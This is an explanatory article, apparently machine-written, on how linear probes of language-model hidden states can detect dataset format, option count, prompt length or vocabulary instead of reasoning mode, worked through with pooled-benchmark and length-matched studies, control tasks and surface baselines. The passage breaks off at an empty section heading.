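# Confounds in probing studies: when a linear probe reads task format, data source, option count or response length instead of the kind of reasoning

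## What a linear probe measures and how a confound enters

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. The method dates from the mid-2010s, when researchers mainly used it to look for grammatical properties, such as part of speech, in word vectors and translation systems. To train a probe, which takes little compute, researchers run the model on texts labelled for a property, save the activations and fit a classifier to them. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), if the classifier then labels new texts well, researchers usually conclude that the model has learned something about the property.

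More recent studies use linear probes for a harder task, which is to identify the kind of processing a model is doing. They train probes to distinguish deduction from other forms of inference, or reasoning from the recall of a stored fact. But texts that call for different kinds of reasoning usually come from different datasets, which also differ in layout, length and vocabulary, so a probe can score very well by telling the datasets apart.

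### Hidden states and the classifier

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, each hidden state has 5,120 entries. A prompt of 200 tokens gives 200 hidden states at every layer, and the researcher has to pick one or combine several.

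Researchers usually probe activations at the last token of the prompt, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. In an autoregressive language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last one can draw on the whole prompt, and the model starts its answer from there. For the same reason, the last position can also carry incidental information, such as the prompt's length, whether it ended in a list of options, and the template's wording.

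For $K$ categories the probe is ordinarily a multinomial logistic regression. It turns a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into one probability per category:

$$P(y=k \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j)}$$

Each category has its own weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ and offset $b_k$, and the prediction is the category with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the correct labels of the training examples more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model stays frozen. Since the probe can only compute weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, it succeeds when flat boundaries separate the categories in the space of hidden states.

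A linear probe is flexible when activations have 5,120 dimensions, as they do in Qwen3-14B. A three-way probe on that model has 15,363 adjustable parameters, while a typical study has a few hundred prompts. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training examples is worthless as evidence.

### Scoring a probe

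Cross-validation tests a probe on examples it was not trained on. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into $k$ equal parts, or folds, trains the probe on all but one, and tests it on the remaining fold. The researcher repeats this until every fold has been used once for testing, then reports the average result. Five folds are common, and a "stratified" split keeps the proportions of the categories the same in each fold.

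Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It must be compared with a baseline, usually the accuracy of random guessing (chance), which is one in three for three categories of equal size. When the categories differ in size, comparing the probe with chance makes it look better than it is. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives chance as 25% for a test with four possible answers, but one answer is correct for 71 of the 191 items, so always giving that answer would score 37%. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report both baselines in *Probing via Prompting*. On a task about which expressions refer to the same thing, their logistic-regression probe reached 81.21% on the language model GPT-2. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but only about three points above the 78.33% from always giving the more common answer.

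When a probe separates two categories, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off or on how common each category is, but, like accuracy, it does depend on which examples the researcher collected.

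### Categories and confounds

A computational category is the kind of processing researchers want to find in a model. The best-known scheme has three reasoning modes: deduction derives what follows from given premises, induction generalises from cases, and abduction picks the best explanation for an observation. Researchers can't directly observe which of these a model performs on a given prompt, so they label the prompt by the task its dataset was built for. Prompts with different labels can therefore also differ in other properties, such as format or the number of answer options.

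A confound is a property that varies with the label and could by itself produce the probe's accuracy. Task format is the layout of the prompt, including whether it is multiple choice or open-ended, whether it has a passage to read, and the fixed wording of the template. Option count is the number of answer choices shown. It is part of the task format but simple enough to treat separately. Response length is the number of tokens the model generates, not counting the prompt. Source identity is the dataset an item came from. It is the broadest of the four because a dataset tends to fix the format and option count and to shift vocabulary and length.

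A confound does more damage the more closely it follows the label. The example here uses eight invented prompts, four deductive and four abductive, and compares two ways of collecting them.

| Item | Category | Options shown, collection A | Options shown, collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deductive | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | deductive | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | deductive | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | deductive | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | abductive | 2 | 2 |
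| 6 | abductive | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | abductive | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | abductive | 2 | 4 |

The rule "four options, so deductive" gets all eight items right in collection A. This is perfect confounding, because option count determines the label exactly. In collection B the rule gets six of eight right, which is partial confounding. The label carries one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the option count leaves none of it in A and about 0.81 bits in B. Unlike collection A, collection B has items that can distinguish a probe that reads option count from one that reads the category, because the first would get items 4 and 8 wrong and the second would get them right.

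Suppose we cross-validate on collection A with four folds, each containing one deductive and one abductive prompt. The rule holds in every training set of six prompts and in every held-out pair, so a probe that reads only option count scores 100% in all four rounds. Using more folds or adding a thousand prompts from the same two sources would not help. Cross-validation estimates a probe's accuracy on new items collected in the same way as the training items. It can expose a probe that has learned peculiarities of individual prompts, but not one that has learned a property shared by all prompts in a category, because that property predicts the label equally well in the test fold. If the label $y$ equals some function $g(c)$ of the confound $c$ for every item, then a probe that computes $y$ and a probe that computes $g(c)$ give identical answers on every item, and no score on that collection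 can differ between them.

Real data often fall between A and B. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a query demands, on three separate scales. The probe got all three right for 94.02% of queries. A classifier that saw only which words the query contained got 83.26%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues, the word-based classifier fell to 38.64% and the probe to 60.45%. The probe still outperformed the word-based classifier, which counts in its favour, but its 34-point drop suggests that much of its original score depended on cues that normally accompany the label. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure in probes for language learners' proficiency and attributes it to cues such as language and topic.

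### Three claims in one

If a linear probe predicts the category of unseen items from hidden states far above chance, the category label is decodable from those states. This result alone doesn't establish that the model represents the category or that it uses it, because each of those claims needs different evidence.

A label is decodable if a classifier of a stated kind can predict it from hidden states on new items from the same collection. High cross-validated accuracy establishes this even when there is a confound, so the label "deductive" is decodable in collection A. But decodability is a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out from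 the vectors anything that one could work out from the text. Restricting the probe to a linear one makes the claim somewhat stronger, because a weighted sum of the hidden state's values must then be enough to extract the information, but a weighted sum can also extract information about format.

The claim that a model represents a category assumes that the probe detects the category itself, not something correlated with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, and found that linear probes with high accuracy often rely heavily on such features. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an example in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements in the hidden states of a LLaMA model, then tested them on negated versions of the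 same statements. Accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance, so whatever the probes had detected matched truth in the original statements but not reliably in the negated ones.

*Representation in large language models* argues that a probe reading a correlated feature can still be informative. The hidden state carries information about the property, even if only through that feature, and not every indirect correlation is spurious. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain treats that as information about objects. The point is fair but applies less well to pooled datasets, where two answer options go with abductive reasoning because of how somebody built a benchmark, rather than because they occur together in the world at large, as light and objects do.

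A probe is trained after the model, so its success does not show whether any later layer uses the information it found. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the model's task. Probes could still predict the property from the model's representations. Some philosophical accounts count a state as a representation only if the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* requires that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal part in that behaviour. A probe alone cannot establish representation by that standard. Probing studies mostly make a weaker claim when they use the word, and confounds threaten that claim first.

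### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known safeguard in the probing literature addresses a different worry, that the probe learns the task by itself and owes little to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word type in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, then every "dog" in every sentence counted as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is useless here. A probe can do well only if it recognises the word and has memorised its arbitrary tag, so the ceiling is the share of test words whose type also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

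$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network was far better at memorising the random tags, so its accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

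Control tasks catch real errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), non-linear probes for object colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probes did as well or better, so the paper does not count colour as decodable in any of the six. One complication is that the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Li and colleagues found that a logistic-regression probe scored 48.75% on random tags with the trained GPT-2 and 35.76% with a copy whose weights they had reset at random.

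None of this addresses confounds. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Word types recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and reuse it at test. A reasoning prompt normally appears only once, so if each prompt gets its own random label, the control probe has nothing to reuse and falls to chance, whatever the real probe is reading. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across artificial sequences and found control accuracy between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Its test sets for word sequences shared no sequence type with the training sets, and the control scores were negative, so selectivity exceeded the real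 probe's own score.

Suppose that each of three reasoning modes comes from its own dataset, in equal numbers, and that a probe reads only format. The probe scores 100% on the real labels and about 33.3% on labels assigned at random to each prompt. Its selectivity, the difference between these scores, is 66.7 points, the highest possible in this set-up. A probe that reads the reasoning mode would get the same result. The random labels could instead be assigned per dataset, the nearest equivalent of assigning them per word type, with a different label for each dataset. But this only renames the categories, so both probes would also score 100% on the control task and have a selectivity of zero. Assigning random labels per prompt removes the labels' link to format as well as to reasoning mode, so selectivity can't show which link produced the accuracy on the real labels.

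*Cosine Misleads* keeps to this limit, concluding from high selectivity only that its result is not an artefact of the type of probe. Other published work claims more for selectivity. *Where meaning lives* (2026) warns that probes may exploit correlations with unrelated properties of words and that they may do well even on permuted labels. It offers selectivity as the control for both problems, but selectivity addresses only the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research. They write that high selectivity shows the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", a page after warning that probes can pick up spuriously correlated features. Their survey ends its discussion of probing with six methodological standards, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and stability across data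 splits, but none of the six is to check whether the categories came from different datasets.

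## A perfect probe on three pooled benchmarks

When each reasoning mode has its own dataset, a prompt's source determines its label exactly. In a study published in July 2026 at an ACL workshop on trustworthy language processing, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues used this design to test whether a successful probe would show that a model represents three reasoning modes separately. The probe scored 100%, but they argued that the score reflects the format of the prompts.

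### Data and prompt

Sahoo and colleagues took 250 items from each of three public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they labelled all the items with the reasoning mode they associated with that benchmark, rather than labelling items individually.

| Benchmark | Assigned mode | What an item asks | Options | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive | a logic question about a short passage | 4 | 250 |
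| ARC-Challenge | inductive | a school science question | 4 | 250 |
| αNLI | abductive | which of two events better explains what happened between two observations | 2 | 250 |

An αNLI item might describe a ball that lies on a lawn in the morning and is flat by the evening, then give two possible accounts of what happened in between.

All items went into the same template, which has an instruction to think step by step and answer with one letter, followed by the context, the question, the options and a closing request for the reasoning and answer. The shared template removes differences in fixed wording, but the layout still varies by benchmark. αNLI prompts list two options, while the others list four. LogiQA prompts contain a passage, while ARC prompts omit the context when it overlapped with the question. The items also differ in length and vocabulary.

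The model was Qwen3-14B, which answered 86% of the items correctly. It can write a long chain of thought before it answers, but Sahoo and colleagues turned this "thinking" mode off to avoid another format confound, since such text is structured differently for each kind of task. The model still wrote visible reasoning steps, as the template required.

The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is identical in all 750 items because every prompt ends in the same words. That token enters the first layer as the same vector each time, so any difference between the categories at a later layer must have come from earlier positions. The model hasn't written any of its reasoning at this point, so the hidden state depends only on the prompt, and the probe can only detect properties of the prompt, such as its layout, its topic or the kind of inference it calls for. This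 gives at best indirect evidence of how the model then solves the problem.

The non-thinking set-up shows that the input is enough for perfect separation. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that input format alone is enough, which is a slightly stronger claim, because the input also includes the content of each question.

### The result and its geometry

At layer 32 of 40, the linear probe labelled every held-out prompt correctly, against a chance level of 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues also found that the hidden states form three well-separated clouds of points, one per category, and that the clouds differ in shape. This looks like further evidence for three kinds of processing.

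One measure was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the points of a cloud vary locally. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball sits in three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. The estimator compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$:

$$\hat{d} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_{2,i}}{r_{1,i}}\right)^{-1}$$

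As the number of dimensions grows, the distances to the first and second neighbours tend to become more nearly equal, so the logarithm of their ratio gets closer to zero and the estimate rises. The three clouds had intrinsic dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6, far below the 5,120 entries of each hidden state. The second neighbour was typically 5.0% farther away than the first in the cloud with the lowest dimension and 3.0% farther in the cloud with the highest. With 250 independent points per cloud, each estimate would have a standard error of about 6%, so the gap between the two higher values is less than two standard errors.

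Even a reliable difference in intrinsic dimension would not be specific to reasoning, because the measure reflects how many ways the prompts within a dataset vary. Passages in a uniform exam style probably vary in fewer ways than everyday stories do, and a collection of recipes would probably also differ in intrinsic dimension from a collection of weather reports.

The other main measure was hull contamination. The convex hull of a cloud of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, and contamination is the share of points from other categories that fall inside it. Sahoo and colleagues approximated the hull by counting a point as inside if its distance to the $k$-th nearest member of the category was within the 90th percentile of those distances among the members themselves. An exact hull would be of little use because 250 points in 5,120 dimensions enclose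 no volume, and a new prompt from the same dataset would almost always fall outside. Contamination was at most 1.5%, so the clouds barely overlapped.

A difference in layout is enough to produce this too. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a part $\mathbf{u}$, which varies from prompt to prompt in the same way in all three datasets, and a fixed vector $\mathbf{f}_s$, which depends only on the layout of dataset $s$:

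$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}_s$$

The centres of the clouds for datasets $s$ and $t$ then lie $\lVert \mathbf{f}_s - \mathbf{f}_t \rVert$ apart. Once this distance is large compared with the spread of $\mathbf{u}$, contamination falls to zero and a linear probe makes no mistakes, even though the prompts differ only in layout. The study's separation ratio also grows with this distance, because it divides the distance between two centres by the average radius of the clouds. Intrinsic dimension would stay the same, because moving a whole cloud leaves the distances inside it unchanged. So a fixed shift can explain the low contamination without involving reasoning. The differing dimensions need a separate explanation, also unrelated to reasoning, which is that some datasets are more varied than others.

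### Predicting the dataset

Sahoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which benchmark a prompt came from, and it too scored 100%. This was guaranteed, because the deductive prompts all came from LogiQA, the inductive ones from ARC and the abductive ones from αNLI. Both probes sort the same inputs into the same three groups, so on the same folds they are the same classifier with different label names.

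The source test makes the flaw in the design hard to overlook, but it adds no evidence about what the probe detects, because a probe that detected deduction itself would have scored the same.

This limits the study's recommendation that researchers who probe across datasets should always report source accuracy next to mode accuracy and treat equal scores as a warning. When each mode has its own dataset, the scores are equal whatever the probe has picked up, and checking how the researchers assigned the labels would give the same warning. The comparison becomes informative when the two sets of labels differ. If two datasets both supplied deductive items, for instance, a source probe would have to distinguish them and a mode probe would not. Even then, high source accuracy would show only that the source is decodable, and the mode probe might still rely on something else.

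*Excess Separability* (2026) calls for a stronger control in a related problem, detecting from hidden states whether a model saw a benchmark during training. The label there also distinguishes two sets of items. The paper requires both a test with randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the sets. This classifier can fail where the probe succeeds, so its score provides information that a source probe's score cannot.

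Researchers still train probes with one dataset per category. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) includes a probe for reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its positive examples come from HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, and its negative examples from TriviaQA, whose questions ask for a single fact. The paper argues that using general-knowledge questions on both sides controls for syntactic structure and isolates the extra computation needed to link facts. This does remove some obvious differences, and the two datasets are better matched than LogiQA and αNLI, but the dataset a question comes from still determines its label exactly. Crowdworkers wrote the HotpotQA questions to fit a multi-step scheme, and quiz enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions, so the two sets can differ in phrasing and length for reasons unrelated to what a model has to compute.

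### Leaving out the two-option benchmark

Option count is the most obvious difference among the three benchmarks. To check whether it explains the result, Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI, which left 500 prompts from LogiQA and ARC, all with four options. The probe's accuracy stayed near perfect.

Unlike the source test, this check could have come out differently. A drop to 50% accuracy, the chance level for two equal categories, would have shown that the probe could not tell LogiQA from ARC without differences in option count. Accuracy barely changed even though option count is constant in the subset, so option count can't be the whole explanation. The full result already suggested this, because a probe using only option count could not have separated the two four-option benchmarks. The three-way probe may still have used option count to pick out αNLI, since that is the easiest way to do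 it.

The subset removes option count as a confound, since both sides have four options, and the supposed difference between deduction and induction remains. But reasoning type is still perfectly confounded with source dataset. LogiQA prompts have a passage of argument, while ARC prompts usually go straight to a question about science. A classifier could use the presence of a passage, the prompt's length or words such as "mineral" and "energy", and these would work as well as they did before the option counts were matched. Matching option count rules out only that feature, and there is no clear limit to how many others differ between two independently built datasets.

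The study's broader claim, that format confounds fully explain the separation, therefore needs other evidence. Sahoo and colleagues rely mainly on a regression that removes source identity, option count and response length from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy then falls to chance.

### Whether the labels name kinds of reasoning

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct and questioned only whether the probe detects what they name. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) traces the division into deduction, induction and abduction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It classifies inferences by how the premises support the conclusion. The paper describes deduction as deterministic and the other two as probabilistic. This classification doesn't imply that a language model has a separate mechanism for each kind of inference.

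The benchmarks can be checked against formal definitions. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) counts reasoning as deductive if every intermediate step and the answer follow logically from what came before. Its definition of abduction includes a set of candidate hypotheses to choose from, which closely matches αNLI, where each question has two. LogiQA fits the definition of deduction reasonably well, although a model can answer any multiple-choice question by comparing the options and discarding the less plausible ones, which is closer to abduction.

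Of the three benchmarks, ARC fits its label, induction, least well. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* locates induction in language models mainly in learning from examples in the prompt, and an ARC item normally gives no examples to generalise from. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced ARC, says its questions draw on different styles of reasoning. One example, listed under multi-step reasoning, asks which property of a mineral can be determined by looking. Another, listed under explanation, asks why steam can cook food. Neither requires a generalisation, and the steam question could be classed as abduction.

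The original classification was rough. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, point out that it covered 100 questions, lacked clear definitions of the types and included no information about the quality of the labels. They wrote new definitions and had ten annotators apply them to questions from the Challenge Set, the part of ARC that Sahoo and colleagues used. Such classifications label the type of reasoning question by question, whereas the probing study gave all 250 ARC items the same label.

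Papers differ on how separable deduction, induction and abduction are in practice. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, treats abduction as a distinctive mode and compares models' results on abductive benchmarks with their results on deductive and inductive ones. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) presents a puzzle that requires all three together. Given a starting board and a target board, a model must work out what each action does to the board (deduction), find reusable rules for combining actions (induction) and infer a plausible sequence of actions that leads from one board to the other (abduction). The paper describes these demands as interdependent. If many real tasks are like this, labeling each dataset with a single mode is crude, even when the datasets are well chosen.

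Sahoo and colleagues argue that noisy labels strengthen their case. This is true for their main point, because the less accurately the labels describe reasoning, the less a perfect score can be due to reasoning. Suppose half of the ARC items really called for deduction. A probe that identified the true reasoning mode of every prompt would then disagree with the assigned label on 125 of the 750 items and score 83.3%. The actual probe scored 100%, so it must have used something that follows the dataset more closely than the mode of reasoning does.

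However, the same label noise also weakens their suggestion that Qwen3-14B solves all three kinds of task with a largely uniform strategy. They based this partly on finding little that was specific to a mode in the model's written reasoning or its response to steering. If the ARC items are a mixture, a comparison between benchmarks could miss differences between modes that do exist in the model.

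### One model

All the experiments used Qwen3-14B. This hardly affects the design flaw, because the mode labels and source labels would coincide whichever model was used. But the accuracy on the four-option subset, the geometric measurements and the idea of a uniform strategy are based on one model and could differ in another. Sahoo and colleagues call for replication on Llama, Mistral and GPT-4, though outside researchers could not probe GPT-4 because OpenAI does not release its hidden states.

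Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, cite the study's warning about format as a reason to check their own probe, which predicts whether a model's attempt at a mathematics problem will end in a correct answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. It fell to 0.73 and 0.72 when they regressed out five variables that can predict correctness without hidden states, such as the length of the attempt and the difficulty of the problem. Here the labels were not tied to a dataset, since a model can get both right and wrong answers within the same benchmark, and even on the same problem in different attempts. The confounds therefore only partly matched the labels, and Subhnil and colleagues could estimate how much of the probe's performance remained without them. They also trained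 a classifier on eleven features of the written text alone, which reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, only slightly below the probe.

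## Predicting the label without the model: length, option count and vocabulary baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier that predicts the label from properties of the prompt, such as its length or its words, without using hidden states. If prompt length alone predicts the label with 96% accuracy, a probe with 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The baseline needs only the labelled prompts, and unlike a probe for source identity, it can fail to predict the label.

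### Running the same analysis on the confounds

Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem, because they also train linear classifiers on high-dimensional recordings of brain activity to predict which task condition a person was in. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend repeating the main analysis, unchanged, on variables of the experimental design (such as trial order), on control measurements (such as reaction times) and on simulated data with no effect. In a probing study, the counterparts are option count, prompt length and shuffled labels.

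They insist on keeping the method the same because a different one can miss the problem. In their example, a participant does conditions A and B once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so any effect of order should cancel out. The measured signal depends only on order and is 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second. Condition A yields 10, 10, 20 and 20, and B yields 20, 20, 10 and 10. A t-test, which compares averages, finds no difference.

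A cross-validated classifier, by contrast, has an accuracy of 0%. Holding out a run in which A came first leaves one such run and two in which B came first, so A averages 16.7 in the training data and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that high values mean A, but in the held-out run high values mean B. The same reversal happens in every fold. If reaction times follow the same order effect, a t-test on them also finds no difference between A and B, but the classifier's 0% accuracy reveals the confound.

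Similar average prompt lengths across categories do not rule out length as a confound. The researcher should also train a classifier on length, using the same folds as the probe. This baseline can still miss length differences that the probe can use, because a logistic regression on a single number can only place one cut-off between two categories. If one category has medium-length prompts and the other has both short and long ones, no cut-off works well. The hidden states, however, may represent length along several directions, which would let a linear probe separate the two categories. Giving the baseline length in bins, rather than as one number, lets it learn this pattern too.

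Testing on data with no effect is useful because probes can score above the random-choice rate even there. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. A random choice is right 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time, for reasons Kirin has not found. The weakest probe trained on real labels scored 40%, 12 points above chance but only 6 above its own shuffled control.

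### How far option count goes

For the three pooled benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues used, the best score that option count can give follows from the design. The 250 abductive prompts show two options, and the other 500 show four. The best rule labels every two-option prompt abductive, which is always right, and gives all four-option prompts one of the two remaining labels, which is right half the time:

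$$\frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 66.7\%$$

A logistic regression should find this rule, since it needs only a cut-off between two and four. Cross-validation doesn't change the figure, because each stratified test fold has 50 prompts per category and the rule gets 100 of the 150 right.

Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for this classifier and describe it as partial separation. But 33.3% is chance, which fits neither that description nor the design. The 66.7% figure is calculated from the design, not reported in their paper. A classifier scores 33.3% if it gives every prompt the same label, which would happen if the option count were the same for all 750 prompts. The code might, for example, have counted the four letters in the template's instruction instead of the options listed. This is a guess, because Sahoo and colleagues do not explain the figure.

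The corrected number would help the paper's argument. Predicting the label from option count alone, without the model, is right twice as often as guessing. All the errors come from confusing LogiQA with ARC. A baseline using prompt length or vocabulary could probably have separated the two, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Matching prompts by length

Nabi (2026) ran both kinds of baseline in *Beyond Fixed Directions* for a different pair of categories, reasoning and factual recall. Nabi started from an earlier claim that a single direction in the hidden states separates the two categories, and used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states.

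Nabi first compared reasoning prompts from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, with recall prompts from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 96.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi therefore treated the comparison as a warning, not as evidence about the model.

Pairing each reasoning prompt with a recall prompt of almost the same length controls for length, but it left only 20 prompts because few mathematics problems were as short as a PopQA question. That was too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights. Nabi then added two datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and TriviaQA, which gave 97,477 prompts after removing duplicates. Sorting these into bins ten tokens wide and balancing the categories across bins produced 200 prompts of each kind.

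Binning keeps more data than pairing but matches less exactly, since two prompts in the same bin can differ by up to nine tokens. That may be why length still predicted the label somewhat better than chance. Matching may also make the prompts less typical of their categories. Mathematics problems tend to be longer than trivia questions, so the matched set must favour short problems and long questions.

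The study's second baseline used word counts weighted by TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the number for word $w$ in prompt $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = n_{w,d}\,\log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n_{w,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of prompts and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word such as "the", which occurs in nearly every prompt, gets a weight close to zero, while "triangle" gets a high one. A logistic regression then learns which words go with which category. In this form, the method ignores word order.

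| Classifier, on the 400 length-matched prompts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64.75% | 0.6645 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 96.00% | 0.9911 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.4816 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1.0000 |

Length matching weakened the length confound, but vocabulary still predicts the label almost perfectly. The source dataset also determines the label, because each of the four datasets supplies only one category.

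### Accuracy in the first layer

The results by layer support the same conclusion. Nabi projected the hidden states at the first of the 28 layers onto the line between the two category averages and got an AUROC of about 0.992, practically the same as TF-IDF. A single layer can do little more than collect information about individual tokens at the prompt's last position, which is close to counting words. Nabi also suggests that the early layers may reflect vocabulary and format. The later layers, where any reasoning would have to happen, could raise the AUROC only from about 0.992 to 1.

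Sahoo and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-14B, where accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily to 100% at layer 32. This rise may be an artefact of how they trained the probe rather than a sign that their labels depend on deep processing. Their probe penalises large weights, and hidden states in models of this type tend to grow with depth. The smaller hidden states in early layers require larger weights, so the same penalty restricts the probe more there. The paper describes no rescaling to correct for this.

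Nabi also compares the full probe with classifiers that use only one direction. They reach the same accuracy, and Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction is not spread over several features such as length, vocabulary and format. This evidence is weak because the full probe already uses only one direction. With two categories, a logistic regression checks whether $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is positive, so projecting onto $\mathbf{w}$ reproduces it. The line between the category averages is chosen independently of $\mathbf{w}$, but it combines everything that differs between the categories. If vocabulary shifts the average by a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and format shifts it by $\mathbf{f}$, the averages differ by $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{f}$, which is also a single direction.

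### What the last four points could be

The probe beat TF-IDF by 3.75 points, misclassifying one of 400 prompts at its best layer, while TF-IDF misclassified 16. Nabi concludes that hidden states carry "strictly more separating information than surface lexical statistics alone", but acknowledges that the correlation with vocabulary remains and does not claim a general reasoning direction. Interpreting the gap depends on what a classifier would need to get the other 15 prompts right.

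A probe could outperform the TF-IDF classifier even if the model does not represent reasoning as a category. The probe may only be benefiting from the model's better grasp of vocabulary. The TF-IDF classifier learns about words from the 320 prompts in its training folds, so a word that first appears in the test fold has no effect on its prediction. The language model has learned from a vast amount of text that "hypotenuse" and "radius" occur in similar places, and its hidden states reflect this. A probe can therefore recognise a mathematics problem by words that never occurred in its own training prompts. The probe may also use punctuation, since standard TF-IDF software drops punctuation and single characters, including most mathematical symbols. Or it may detect the style of the sources. GSM8K problems, for example, are short stories that end with a question.

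Like the word vectors that Pimentel and colleagues studied, a hidden state can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. It can contain more than word counts do, since those discard word order. But a gap in accuracy between two classifiers trained on 320 examples also reflects how easily each can learn from the form in which it receives the data, so the gap doesn't measure information.

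A stronger text baseline could use word pairs and symbols, or even another language model that reads the text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, for example, compare probes with TF-IDF and with GPT-5.2, which reads a model's chain of thought and assigns the label.

Kirin's main experiment shows how much the choice of text baseline can matter. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe reads the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on a logic puzzle, and predicts whether the eventual answer will be correct. Kirin excluded responses that an automatic check found to state an answer within those tokens. The probe's AUROC of 0.758 was higher than the 0.641 of a TF-IDF classifier on the same text, but slightly lower than the 0.770 of DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained language model that Kirin fine-tuned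 on that text.

A second fine-tuned reader, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored only 0.552. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, while the probe scored 0.777 under the same change. So when a text reader does worse than a probe, the text may still contain the information, and a different reader or more training data might recover it.

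### Holding the question constant

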